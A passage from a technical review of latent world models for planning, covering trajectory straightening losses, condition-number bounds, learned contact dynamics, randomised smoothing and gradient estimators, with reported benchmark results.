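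Sampling-based planners could help to separate the two explanations, because they use a model's predictions but not its derivatives. If adversarial training mainly makes predictions more reliable, CEM should benefit too. But CEM fell to 30 per cent on Wall, which suggests that the training made the model worse at comparing whole plans in that task, although the gradient-based planner still gained from it with replanning. A more direct test would compare worst-case perturbations with random ones of the same size, using the same data and training time.

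## Penalising bends in latent trajectories

The methods so far mostly shape the function that predicts the next state. Temporal Straightening (2026) also shapes the encoder, so that recorded trajectories are straighter in latent space. Its loss penalises a different kind of curvature from the one PCC penalises.

### Three kinds of curvature

Model curvature is the size of the second derivatives of the function that predicts the next state. Trajectory curvature is how sharply a path through latent space turns from one step to the next. Cost curvature is the size of the second derivatives of the planning cost with respect to the actions.

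Suppose a model rotates a two-dimensional latent state by 30° at every step and then adds the action. The model is linear, so it has no curvature, but its path follows a circle when all actions are zero. Conversely, the one-dimensional model $\hat f(z)=z^2$ has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, yet its path from 2 through 4 and 16 to 256 never turns.

Cost curvature depends on the whole rollout. Let $z_K$ be the predicted latent state after $K$ steps, $z_g$ the encoding of the goal, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $z_K$ with respect to all the actions in the plan. For the cost $\lVert z_K-z_g\rVert^2$, the matrix of second derivatives is

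$$H=2J^\top J+2\sum_i(z_{K,i}-z_{g,i})\,\nabla^2z_{K,i}.$$

If the model is linear, only the first term remains, and the cost is convex, so it has no false minima. The second term contains the model's curvature, which can make the cost curve downwards and create local minima, especially while the prediction is far from the goal.

Gradient descent can be slow even on a convex quadratic cost. For the cost $\tfrac12(100u_1^2+u_2^2)$, it diverges along $u_1$ if the step size exceeds 0.02, and at 0.02 each step reduces $u_2$ by only 2 per cent. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero curvature of the cost, here 100. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by at most $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, so cutting the distance a thousandfold takes up to 7 steps for $\kappa=2$ and 346 for $\kappa=100$. iLQR largely avoids this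 slowdown because it solves the quadratic problem exactly.

The rotating model has a condition number of 1, because rotation changes the direction of an action's effect but not its size. Suppose instead that a model multiplies one latent variable by 1.1 and the other by 0.9 at every step, then adds the action. Without actions, its path along either axis is straight, but the model's condition number over 25 steps is 106, because the effects of early actions grow in one variable and shrink in the other.

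### How Temporal Straightening works

In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) observe that encoders trained on ordinary images produce strongly curved trajectories. This makes the straight-line distance to the goal a poor planning cost. For example, if a trajectory's encodings follow three quarters of a circle, the distance to the endpoint rises from 1.41 to 2 radii over the first third of the path before it falls. A planner that looks a few steps ahead and minimises this distance would set off in the wrong direction.

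For three successive encodings, let $v_t=z_{t+1}-z_t$ and $v_{t+1}=z_{t+2}-z_{t+1}$. The straightening loss is

$$L_{\text{straight}}=1-\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two steps. The loss is 0 if the path goes straight on, 1 for a right-angled turn and 2 for a reversal. Stretching the latent space equally in all directions doesn't change the loss, so it avoids the scale problem of PCC's curvature penalty.

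Wang and colleagues train the encoder and the predictor together on

$$\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-\operatorname{sg}(z_{t+1})\rVert^2+\lambda L_{\text{straight}},$$

with $\lambda=0.1$ in most experiments. There is no decoder to stop the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. Training relies instead on the operation sg, for stop-gradient, which treats the encoding of the next image as a fixed target, so training cannot reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that collapse remains possible in theory, but stop-gradient prevented it in their experiments.

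They tested two kinds of encoder. One is DINOv2, a frozen image encoder that divides each picture into 196 patches, followed by a small trainable network called the projector. The other is an image network trained from scratch. In both cases the predictor works on the features of all the patches, while the straightening loss acts on a learned 128-number summary of them. Straightening the summary worked better than straightening each patch separately, probably because an object moving across the picture enters one patch as it leaves another.

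Prediction training alone straightened the trajectories somewhat, since a straighter path is easier to predict. With the extra loss, distances in latent space came close to the length of the shortest route through a maze, although the training data consisted of inefficient, random trajectories. Wang and colleagues also tried two other losses on PushT, but neither improved planning. One penalised the length of each latent step, and the other was a contrastive loss that pulls neighbouring frames together and pushes distant ones apart.

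### A bound on the condition number

The theory covers linear latent dynamics, $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Bu_t$. Wang and colleagues call a transition $\varepsilon$-straight if $\lVert A-I\rVert\le\varepsilon$, so without an action, a state of length 1 moves by at most $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$, each action adds the displacement $Bu_t$ to the state, so repeating an action moves the state in a straight line.

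After $K$ steps, the state is

$$z_K=A^Kz_0+\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}A^{K-1-t}Bu_t.$$

The model multiplies the effect of an early action by $A$ many times. Each multiplication changes its length by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so the effects of actions can become very uneven over a long plan. Cost curvature depends on the squares of these effects. If $B$ is square and invertible and $\varepsilon<1$, then

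$$\kappa(H)\le\kappa(B)^2\,\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1+\varepsilon)^{2k}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\varepsilon)^{2k}}\le\kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}.$$

Here $\kappa(B)$ is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which $B$ stretches an action. The table uses $\kappa(B)=1$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Steps | Final bound | Tighter bound with the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
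| 0.1 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 15,000 | 106 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The model with factors of 1.1 and 0.9 reaches the tighter bound exactly, so the figure of 15,000 greatly overstates the danger. Each model step in the experiments also covers five environment steps, so a plan of 25 environment steps needs only five model steps.

A small $\varepsilon$ is sufficient for good conditioning in this setting but not necessary, since the rotating model has $\varepsilon=0.52$ and a condition number of 1.

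Training does not control $\varepsilon$ directly either. If all latent steps have the same length $c$ and the cosine between two successive steps is $C$, the proof gives

$$\lVert(A-I)\hat v_t\rVert\le\sqrt{2(1-C)}+\frac{\lVert B\rVert\,\Delta_u}{c},$$

where $\hat v_t$ is the direction of the step and $\Delta_u$ the largest change between successive actions. Even with constant actions, a cosine of 0.99 only guarantees 0.14, and a guarantee of 0.01 requires a cosine of 0.99995. The bound also covers only the directions in which the recorded trajectories moved.

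The requirement that $B$ be invertible is a more serious limitation, because it requires as many action components as latent variables. In the experiments, the latent state has hundreds of variables or more and the action only a few components. Wang and colleagues note that the result then needs further assumptions about what the actions can control. A simple example shows why. Let the latent state consist of a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, with

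$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\varepsilon v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+u_t.$$

Here $\lVert A-I\rVert$ is exactly $\varepsilon$. Over five steps, the condition number is 54 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 5,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. The straighter model is harder to plan with because the force affects the position only through the velocity, and that effect shrinks with $\varepsilon$.

### Planning results

Wang and colleagues tested the straightening loss on four tasks, with goals 25 environment steps away. Wall has two rooms joined by a door, the simple maze is U-shaped, the medium maze has more corridors, and PushT is the block-pushing task. Each figure is the percentage of 150 open-loop plans that succeeded, with or without the loss.

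| Task | Encoder | Gradient, without | Gradient, with | CEM, without | CEM, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINOv2 and projector | 80.0 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Simple maze | DINOv2 and projector | 44.0 | 94.0 | 75.3 | 94.0 |
| Medium maze | DINOv2 and projector | 72.0 | 82.7 | 92.7 | 86.7 |
| PushT | DINOv2 and projector | 70.0 | 77.3 | 71.3 | 80.0 |
| Wall | From scratch | 1.3 | 84.7 | 1.3 | 90.0 |
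| Simple maze | From scratch | 14.7 | 64.7 | 20.7 | 83.3 |
| Medium maze | From scratch | 18.7 | 80.7 | 24.0 | 89.3 |
| PushT | From scratch | 71.3 | 70.7 | 56.0 | 72.7 |

The simple maze with projected features gives the clearest evidence that straightening makes the search easier. Without straightening, CEM found successful plans in 75 per cent of trials and gradient descent in only 44, so many of the gradient planner's failures were search errors. With straightening, both planners reached 94 per cent. CEM's improvement suggests that the model or the distance to the goal also became more reliable.

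The enormous gains for encoders trained from scratch have a different explanation, which is that the straightening loss seems to have kept the representation from degrading. On Wall without straightening, CEM failed as often as gradient descent, so an easier search alone would hardly have helped. Wang and colleagues describe these baseline scores as abnormally low and suspect that the features had degraded. Training without straightening was also so unstable that they had to lower the learning rate.

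Straightening also narrowed the gap between the planners on the medium maze, from 21 points to 4, but partly because CEM's score fell from 92.7 to 86.7. Both that drop and the gains on PushT with projected features could be due to chance. The three sets of test episodes also do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

CEM performed at least as well as gradient descent in every case with straightening. But it needed at least 200 samples in each of 10 rounds to do well, which took about ten times as long as 100 gradient steps. Straightening makes gradient descent a reasonable choice when planning speed matters, much as adversarial training did.

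Replanning raised most scores further. When the planner replanned, straightening raised the gradient planner's score from 81.3 to 100 per cent on the simple maze with projected features, and from 70.7 to 91.3 per cent on PushT with the encoder trained from scratch. But when the projector compressed the whole image into a single vector, straightening left the PushT score at 2.0 per cent open loop and lowered it from 11.3 to 8.7 per cent with replanning.

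When the distance to the goal was doubled, straightening still helped on the medium maze but did not clearly help on PushT, where contact with the block changes the dynamics abruptly. On the maze, it raised success with projected features from 72 to 88 per cent with replanning. On PushT, the same measure fell from 26.7 to 24.0 per cent, below the 27.3 per cent of the original frozen features. With the encoder trained from scratch, PushT success fell from 13.3 to 10.7 per cent open loop and rose from 29.3 to 33.3 per cent with replanning. All of these PushT differences could be due to chance. In one failure that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the predicted images reach the target but the real block does not, so the plan failed because of model error.

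### Matching the angles between actions

If an agent moves right and then up, its path really does turn. The straightening loss penalises this turn, although it follows from the actions and the model has to represent it. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, object that straightening takes no account of how actions shape the latent steps. Their alternative compares the angles between latent steps with the angles between the actions that caused them:

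$$L_{\text{CGS}}=\frac1{N(N-1)}\sum_{t\ne s}\bigl[\cos(v_t,v_s)-\cos(u_t,u_s)\bigr]^2.$$

The sum runs over all pairs in a short window of $N=3$ transitions. For the move right and then up, the cosine between the actions is 0, so the new loss is smallest if the latent path also turns by 90°. A latent turn of 45° would lower the straightening loss from 1 to 0.29 but raise this pair's contribution to the new loss from 0 to 0.5. When successive actions point the same way, both losses are smallest for a straight path.

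Unlike straightening, the new loss also addresses the factor $\kappa(B)^2$ in the bound. Suppose $A=I$ and $B$ multiplies one action component by 1 and the other by 0.1. A constant action then produces a straight path, but $\kappa(B)^2=100$. Fu and Ning prove that for linear dynamics their loss reaches zero only if $A=I$ and $B^\top B=cI$ for some constant $c$, so every action direction has an equally strong effect. The cost then has the same curvature in every direction that affects the final state, and gradient descent with the right step size needs only one step. The proof assumes that all actions have the same length, as do all latent steps, and that the data vary in every direction of the combined state and action space.

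These conditions describe the encoder's output on recorded transitions, but the planner uses the predictor. Fu and Ning point out that the guarantee carries over only if the predictor responds to actions the same way the encodings do.

For their main experiments, they added each loss to LeWorldModel. The tasks were PushT, as before; Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube; TwoRooms, which resembles Wall; and Reacher, which uses a two-joint arm. The sampling planners used 128 candidates in each of 30 rounds. The figures are percentage success rates over 150 episodes.

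| Task | Planner | LeWorldModel | With straightening | With angle matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | MPPI | 64.0 | 64.7 | 77.3 |
| PushT | CEM | 89.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| PushT | Gradient | 85.3 | 82.7 | 89.3 |
| Cube | MPPI | 59.3 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Cube | CEM | 63.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Cube | Gradient | 59.3 | 65.3 | 71.3 |
| TwoRooms | MPPI | 92.0 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| TwoRooms | CEM | 76.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
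| TwoRooms | Gradient | 41.3 | 65.3 | 70.7 |
| Reacher | MPPI | 65.3 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| Reacher | CEM | 83.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| Reacher | Gradient | 76.7 | 81.3 | 82.0 |

Angle matching clearly improved on plain LeWorldModel on Cube and TwoRooms. It convincingly beat ordinary straightening only with MPPI on PushT. The other differences between the two methods are small enough to be chance, and each column comes from one trained model per task. On Cube, Fu and Ning also tailored the loss to the task by comparing only the arm's commanded displacements, and only while the gripper was closing on the cube. A version using all the actions was still effective.

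The idea fails on Reacher, because the same torque moves the fingertip in different directions depending on how the arm is bent. The angle between two torques is therefore a poor guide to the angle between the resulting movements. Fu and Ning trained a small network to predict the fingertip's movement from the action alone, and it did no better than always guessing the average. When they added the arm's current state as an input, it explained 98 per cent of the variation. On PushT, by contrast, the action alone explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the pusher's movement.

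Fu and Ning also repeated the comparison with projected DINOv2 patches, and straightening helped much less than in Wang and colleagues' tests. On the simple maze, gradient descent already succeeded in 94 per cent of trials without straightening and 96 per cent with it. Straightening lowered success from 88.7 to 87.3 per cent on the medium maze and raised it from 78 to 84 on PushT, where angle matching scored 76.7. When the model used DINOv2's single summary vector instead of the patches, angle matching raised gradient descent's success on all four tasks, for instance from 55.3 to 81.3 per cent on Wall. With the same vector, straightening lowered success on PushT from 46 to 34 per cent.

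### Straight paths on the cube task

In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models with straighter latent paths planned worse on Cube, the opposite of what would be expected if straighter paths make planning easier. They compared LeWorldModel with two models of their own. Besides predicting the next latent state, one learns to infer the action from two successive encodings. The other also learns to infer the measured physical state. They measured straightness as the average cosine between successive latent steps over 100 trajectories.

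| Model | Straightness | Directions holding 95% of the movement | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 17 | 74% |
| Infers actions | 0.62 | 30.2 | 85% |
| Infers actions and physical state | 0.55 | 32.8 | 87% |

The third column shows how a high average can mislead. LeWorldModel's encodings have 192 variables, but its steps lie mostly in 17 directions. In the extreme case of a single direction, a path can only continue or reverse. If it reverses at one turn in ten, the average cosine is 0.8, the same as for a path that bends by 37° at every turn. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in LeWorldModel, where most successive steps were almost parallel and a few nearly reversed. The paths in their own models bent more often but less sharply. Training a model to infer the physical state may also have lowered its score for a good reason, by making real turns of the arm visible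 in latent space.

The comparison does not show that straightness harms planning, because the models differ in their training objectives and LeWorldModel's success rate comes from its original paper rather than from a new run. By contrast, *Sub-JEPA* (2026) describes a variant of LeWorldModel that has straighter paths on both Cube and PushT and also plans better, without any straightening loss. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, trajectories on PushT straightened during training without a loss term that encouraged it, and ended up straighter than those of an earlier model with an explicit loss for smoothness over time.

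Within a single training recipe, straightness was more consistently associated with planning success. When Fu and Ning added the straightening loss to LeWorldModel, the average cosine rose from 0.26 to 0.67 on Cube and from −0.34 to −0.17 on TwoRooms, the two tasks where planning improved most. Planning changed little on PushT, where the cosine rose only from 0.55 to 0.61, and on Reacher, where it stayed near zero. None of these values is close to what the theorem requires. Even a cosine of 0.67 only limits $\varepsilon$ to about 0.8, which gives a bound of about 100 million on the condition number over five steps.

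The measurements are not comparable between papers. Fu and Ning report 0.26 for LeWorldModel on Cube, while Liu and colleagues report 0.69. Differences in training, or in the time between encoded frames, could cause this gap.

### An easier search over the same model

The condition number is a property of the learned model and the planning cost. Improving it, like penalising curvature, can make the search easier without reducing model error.

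One of Fu and Ning's experiments suggests that the model's scoring of plans, rather than the search, is sometimes the obstacle. They trained a network to copy recorded actions, given the encodings of the start and the goal. On Cube with plain LeWorldModel, the network's proposals succeeded in every trial. When CEM tried to improve on these proposals, success fell to 90 per cent with 128 candidates per round and 89 per cent with 256. If CEM had simply missed good plans, more candidates should have helped. The model more likely gave worse plans higher scores. With angle matching, success fell only to 96 per cent. The test problems came from the recorded data, which probably raised the copying network's success rate.

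Missing information can matter more than latent geometry. A single image of Reacher does not show how fast the arm is moving. When Fu and Ning also gave plain LeWorldModel the two preceding images and the actions between them, CEM's success rate rose from 83.3 to 96.0 per cent, while neither straightening nor angle matching had improved it.

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, separated model error from the effects of a misleading distance in LeWorldModel. Like Alrasheed and colleagues, they replaced the predictor with the simulator and left the encoder, the cost and CEM unchanged. In the two-room task with goals 75 steps away, success fell from 24 to 19 per cent. The agent got stuck in places far from the goal where the straight-line distance in latent space was low.

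You and colleagues then replaced this distance with the length of the shortest path through a network of neighbouring training encodings. This path follows the bends of the latent space, and using it does not require retraining the encoder. Success in the two-room task rose to 94 per cent with the learned predictor and 100 per cent with the simulator. On Cube, with goals 25 steps away, the new distance gave 59 per cent success with the learned predictor and 76 per cent with exact predictions. On PushT, with goals 50 steps away, the figures were 61 and 84 per cent. Misleading distances therefore explain nearly all the failures in the two-room task, but model error accounts for a substantial share on Cube and PushT, which involve contact.

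No one appears to have run such a test on a straightened model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in success comes from a better distance or an easier search, and how much from more accurate predictions. Straightening could also make predictions worse if the encoder straightens a path by discarding details that the predictor needs. Running the simulator in place of the predictor, with and without the straightening loss, would separate these effects.

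## Contacts and other abrupt changes in the dynamics

When a foot lands, its downward velocity drops to zero almost instantly. When a finger moves towards a box, the box stays still until the finger touches it. The real dynamics jump or bend sharply at such moments, so a model with low curvature is wrong there. The earlier limit on the Jacobian error does not apply, because it assumes a smooth real system. Even so, planners often find better plans when they model contact as smoother than it really is.

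### What a curvature penalty does to a jump

Suppose the next state rises by $J$ as the current state crosses a narrow region of width $w$. The average slope there is $J/w$. The slope has to rise from about zero to at least this value and fall back within the same width, so the second derivative is of order $J/w^2$ and must reach a magnitude of at least about $4J/w^2$ at some point. A jump of 1 over a width of 0.01 therefore needs a slope of about 100 and a peak curvature of at least about 40,000. Halving the width doubles the slope and quadruples the curvature.

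The only way to reduce this curvature without shrinking the jump is to widen it. To see by how much, suppose that the data lie evenly on both sides of the jump and that the model replaces it with a straight ramp of width $w$. Up to a common factor for the density of the data, the squared prediction error is $J^2w/12$. Once the ramp is a few times wider than the noise scale $\delta$, the curvature penalty is about $1.06\,J^2\delta^3/w^2$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the sum is smallest at

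$$w\approx2.9\,\delta\,\lambda^{1/3}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$ and a weight of 1, the values that Levine and colleagues used, the best ramp is 0.29 wide, about 30 times the true width. A weight of 8 doubles the width to 0.59. More data does not narrow the ramp, because it increases both terms equally. An encoder cannot easily remove the jump. If it moved the states on the two sides of the contact far apart, the jump would reappear one step earlier, where nearby states can lead to opposite sides.

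The blur can bias a plan toward intermediate outcomes that the real system cannot produce. Suppose a finger moves to position $u$, giving an object a velocity of 1 if $u\ge0$ and leaving it at rest otherwise. The planner minimises the squared error between the object's velocity and a target of 0.3. The blurred model predicts a velocity of exactly 0.3 at $u=-0.058$, just short of the object, so the planner chooses that position. The object does not move, and the squared error is 0.09 instead of the predicted zero.

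### Why networks learn stiff contact badly

Neural networks tend to blur contacts even without a smoothness penalty. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured this on a 10-centimetre cube rolling like a die in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They varied only the contact stiffness. The cube's maximum depth in the ground averaged 40 millimetres at the softest setting and 12 millimetres at the hardest, which is close to MuJoCo's default. Real rigid objects deform far less.

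For each stiffness, they simulated 10,000 rolls with slightly noisy measurements. They then trained recurrent networks to predict the next velocity from the previous 16 states, tuning the training settings separately for each stiffness.

Some of the error is unavoidable. When a cube lands on a corner, a tiny difference in its position determines which way it tips, so even a perfect model mispredicts the outcome from a noisy measurement. To measure this effect, Parmar and colleagues ran the simulator itself from the noisy states. Its one-step error was 26 times as large for the hardest contact as for the softest, but this error accounted for only about half of the networks' training error on hard contact.

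More data helped much less with hard contact. Increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 rolls reduced the gap between training and test error more than a hundredfold for the two softer settings, but less than tenfold for the hardest. Over 50 predicted steps, networks trained on 5,000 hard rolls did worse than networks trained on 50 soft ones.

Parmar and colleagues attribute this partly to the tendency of common training methods to select the smoothest function that fits the data. Their tuning results are consistent with this explanation. Weight decay, which favours smoother functions by pulling a network's weights towards zero, improved the models of the two softer contacts, but the model of the hardest contact did best without it. The researchers tried only three values of weight decay, so this is weak evidence at most. The cube has no motors, so the experiment cannot measure how much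 these errors would harm a plan.

### Learning the geometry instead of the jump

Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, avoid fitting the jump directly. Their model learns the distance $\phi$ between two surfaces as a function of the object's position and orientation. As a cube falls, the height of each corner above the ground changes smoothly, although the cube's velocity jumps on landing. A contact solver of the kind used in physics simulators then produces the jump from the rules

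$$\phi\ge0,\qquad \lambda_n\ge0,\qquad \phi\,\lambda_n=0,$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the impulse with which the ground pushes the object. The surfaces cannot overlap, the ground can only push, and it pushes only when the surfaces touch. Another rule makes friction oppose sliding.

Comparing the solver's predictions with the data would bring the jump back into training, because a slight change in the learned ground height can decide whether an impact occurs at all. The loss therefore starts from the recorded velocities. Since the mass and gravity are known, they reveal the impulse $F$ that the ground must have delivered, and the loss measures how well the learned geometry can account for it. For a mass falling straight down, it is

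$$\min_{\lambda_n\ge0}\ \phi^2\lambda_n^2+(F-\lambda_n)^2=\frac{F^2\phi^2}{1+\phi^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the learned distance to the ground just after impact. The correct value is zero, and the loss falls smoothly to zero as the learned ground approaches the real one.

Pfrommer, Halm and Posa tested ContactNets on 570 tosses of a real acrylic cube, tracked by three cameras. The baseline was a network that predicts the contact impulse directly. With 32 training tosses, ContactNets at least matched the position accuracy that the baseline reached with 256, and predicted rotation better. On average, the baseline's predicted cube sank into the table by more than 20 per cent of its width, compared with just under 2 per cent for the best version of ContactNets. More training data barely changed the baseline's figure.

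The comparison gives ContactNets an advantage, because its best version has built into it the fact that a shape with corners is hitting a flat surface. Both methods also receive the exact motion without contact, and ContactNets assumes rigid objects that do not bounce. The paper does not use the model for planning, but it does suggest that a smoothness penalty would be safer on the learned distance than on the next state. The solver could then still produce a jump, which a penalty on the next state would blur.

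More recent models also separate contact from the rest of the motion. *FlashNeRD* (2026) uses a network to predict a robot's free motion and a conventional simulator to handle its contacts with objects. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) instead gives the network an estimate of whether contact is occurring, so that the network can switch abruptly between kinds of motion.

### Randomised smoothing

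An exact model of contact can still be hard to plan with. If a finger starts some distance from a box, a small change in its movement has no effect on the box. The derivative is zero, and iLQR has no reason to move the finger closer. Suh, Pang and Tedrake (2021), in *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing*, address this by averaging the dynamics over random perturbations:

$$\bar f(x)=\mathbb E\,f(x+w).$$

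Some of the perturbed movements hit the box, so the slope of the average leads the finger towards the box. Averaging also removes small local minima, such as the many in $x^2+0.1\sin(20x)$, one of the paper's examples. Averaging this function over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 shrinks the sine term to about 1 per cent of its original height, and only one minimum remains.

Their planner extends iLQR to handle limits on states and actions. At each point of the nominal trajectory, it draws 100 perturbations. It then either averages the Jacobians at the perturbed points or chooses the matrices $A$ and $B$ that minimise

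$$\sum_i\bigl\lVert f(\bar x+w_i,\bar u+v_i)-f(\bar x,\bar u)-A\,w_i-B\,v_i\bigr\rVert^2.$$

The curvature penalty squares the same gap but reduces it by changing the model. The planner leaves the dynamics unchanged and searches for the linear approximation that fits them best over a region the size of the noise. Its rollouts use the exact dynamics, and the noise shrinks with each iteration.

The amortised version of the curvature penalty could serve the same purpose. If training adjusted only its extra outputs, $A_\phi$ and $B_\phi$, and left the predictions alone, iLQR would get smoothed derivatives from a model that still predicts sharp contacts.

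Suh, Pang and Tedrake tested their planner on simulated manipulation tasks, with the simulator as the model. In box pushing and box pivoting, the robot started out of contact with the box. The planner made no progress with exact derivatives but succeeded with smoothed ones. In a task with a two-fingered hand that started in contact, exact derivatives lowered the objective but made the search unstable. CEM converged more slowly than the smoothed planner on every task, though it beat exact derivatives on box pushing. A drawback of smoothing is that the averaged dynamics contain forces that act before the objects touch.

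*Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022) combined a smoothed contact model with sampling-based motion planning. The method achieved results comparable to those of reinforcement learning with far less computation.

### Biased and noisy derivatives

The slope of a smoothed function is easy to estimate badly. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compare two estimates, both based on $N$ random perturbations $w_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

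$$\hat g_1=\frac1N\sum_if'(x+w_i),\qquad \hat g_0=\frac1{N\sigma^2}\sum_i\bigl[f(x+w_i)-f(x)\bigr]w_i.$$

The first-order estimate $\hat g_1$ averages derivatives. The zeroth-order estimate $\hat g_0$ uses only function values, as a sampling-based planner does.

If a function jumps by 1 at $x=0$ and is flat on both sides, smoothing it with $\sigma=0.1$ gives a slope of about 4 at the jump. The first-order estimate of this slope is zero however many samples it uses, because the original function's derivative is zero on both sides. Every sample gives the same value, so the samples don't reveal the error. The zeroth-order estimate is correct on average.

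Simulators often replace such a jump with a steep ramp, which makes the first-order estimate correct on average but hardly more useful. If the ramp is 0.01 wide, the derivative on it is 100, and a sample lands there 4 per cent of the time. Ten samples all miss the ramp 67 per cent of the time, which makes the estimate zero again. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. For a single sample, the standard deviation is about 20 for the first-order estimate and 3 for the zeroth-order one.

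Suh and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated tasks. When one block pushed another through a spring, the first-order estimate led to better plans if the spring was soft, but the zeroth-order estimate did better if it was 100 times as stiff. In a friction task, the first-order estimate did better at first, but the plan soon got worse because the derivatives did not reflect that the contact was about to slip off the box. In a tennis-like task, the policy trained on first-order estimates still missed many balls. They therefore propose a weighted average of the two estimates that gives the first-order estimate less weight when the two disagree.

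Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these tests and confirmed the bias in tasks with true discontinuities, but found that the problem in the stiff pushing task was noise. They then trained a simulated hopper with contacts 50 times as stiff as in earlier work, and a simulated four-legged robot with contacts 10 times as stiff. The best method weighted the two estimates by their variance at every time step, with no test for discontinuities. For ordinary walking robots, noisy derivatives may therefore matter more than biased ones.

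### What to smooth

The finger example shows why it matters whether one smooths the model or the planning objective. Smoothing the model with noise of 0.1 makes the predicted velocity rise gradually from 0 to 1, passing through 0.3 at $u=-0.052$, where the predicted cost is zero. Smoothing the objective instead averages the costs of the outcomes under the unsmoothed model. Missing the object costs 0.09 and hitting it costs 0.49, so the average never falls below 0.09. The smoothed objective still has a slope for the planner to follow, but it does not assign zero cost to a velocity of 0.3, which cannot occur.

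A third option is to smooth only the derivatives. *DiffContact* (2026) simulates hard contact in the forward rollout and relaxes it only when computing derivatives. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps contact stiff and smooths only around impacts. When a foot strikes the ground, its simulator runs several copies with slightly different foot positions and velocities, and continues from their average. This slightly smooths the forward motion as well as the derivatives. Policies trained this way worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training.

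These methods need a reasonably accurate simulator. A curvature penalty on a learned model smooths both its predictions and its derivatives, so the planner has no unsmoothed model against which to check its plan.

### Smoothness in learned models of contact

Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of smoothness in learned models with contact, in *PWM*. In a toy problem, they threw a ball towards a wall that it sticks to, and looked for the angle that gave the longest throw. They fitted two networks to predict the distance from the angle, then used gradient descent on each to search for the best angle.

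| Function searched | Fitting error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 0 | 16.85 |
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Smoother network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The smoother network fitted the data less well but led to a much better throw. In this example, though, the network smooths the objective, not the dynamics.

Georgiev and colleagues also trained three world models of a four-legged robot, with activation functions that regularised the model to different degrees. The more regularised models had higher prediction error but eventually produced better policies, although learning was faster at first with the least regularised one. The prediction errors are hard to compare because each model has its own latent space, and the activation functions may change more than smoothness. In a separate test on the hopper, stiffer contact cut reward by 48 per cent for a method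 that differentiates the simulator, while policies trained in the learned model did about as well as before. This fits the earlier result that spectral normalisation improved policies while making the model's gradients more biased.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Prismatic World Model*. They argue that a single network averages over different kinds of contact, such as sticking and sliding, and so gives the planner misleading predictions. Their model combines four networks, and a fifth sets the weight of each for the current situation. Across 30 simulated tasks, it scored 0.531 on average, compared with 0.430 for TD-MPC2, a planner with a single-network world model.

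They also moved humanoid controllers from a simulator with soft contact to one with stiff contact. The success rate was 88 per cent with their model, 24 per cent with an ordinary mixture of networks and 12 per cent with a single network. Most of the gain came with an added constraint that forces the networks' outputs to be orthogonal, so switching between networks does not fully explain it. The mixing weights change continuously, so the model can switch quickly but cannot produce a true jump.

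Georgiev and colleagues differentiate through their model to train a policy, which benefits from smooth gradients. Li and colleagues mostly use theirs to compare candidate plans, which depends on the model's predictions. Smoothness may therefore help policy training but harm plan comparison, even on the same robot.

Smoothing the wrong function can also cause errors far from the contact. *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (2026) examines a penalty on the slope of a value function that estimates the remaining cost of reaching a goal. In a task where an agent must fetch an object, the penalty distorted the estimates across broad regions where the agent was not yet holding the object. The object's position affects the value there, but the agent cannot change that position until it makes contact.

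No study appears to apply a curvature penalty to a learned model for contact-rich planning. None of the five tasks that Levine and colleagues used requires a robot to push, grasp or land on anything. The nearest evidence comes from methods that limit the slope, change the activation functions or straighten latent paths, and straightening did not clearly help with distant goals in block pushing. A direct test would train the same contact model with several penalty weights, then compare iLQR with a sampling-based planner on each. If the penalty helped iLQR but harmed the sampling-based planner, it would be improving the model's derivatives while making its predictions worse.

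## Errors far from the training data

Contact makes the dynamics curve sharply in regions that the training data can cover. Real dynamics also curve in regions without data, where a learned model can be perfectly smooth but badly wrong.

Suppose a motor changes the velocity $v$ of a wheel by the action $u$, up to a limit of 1 in either direction:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\max(-1,\min(1,u_t)).$$

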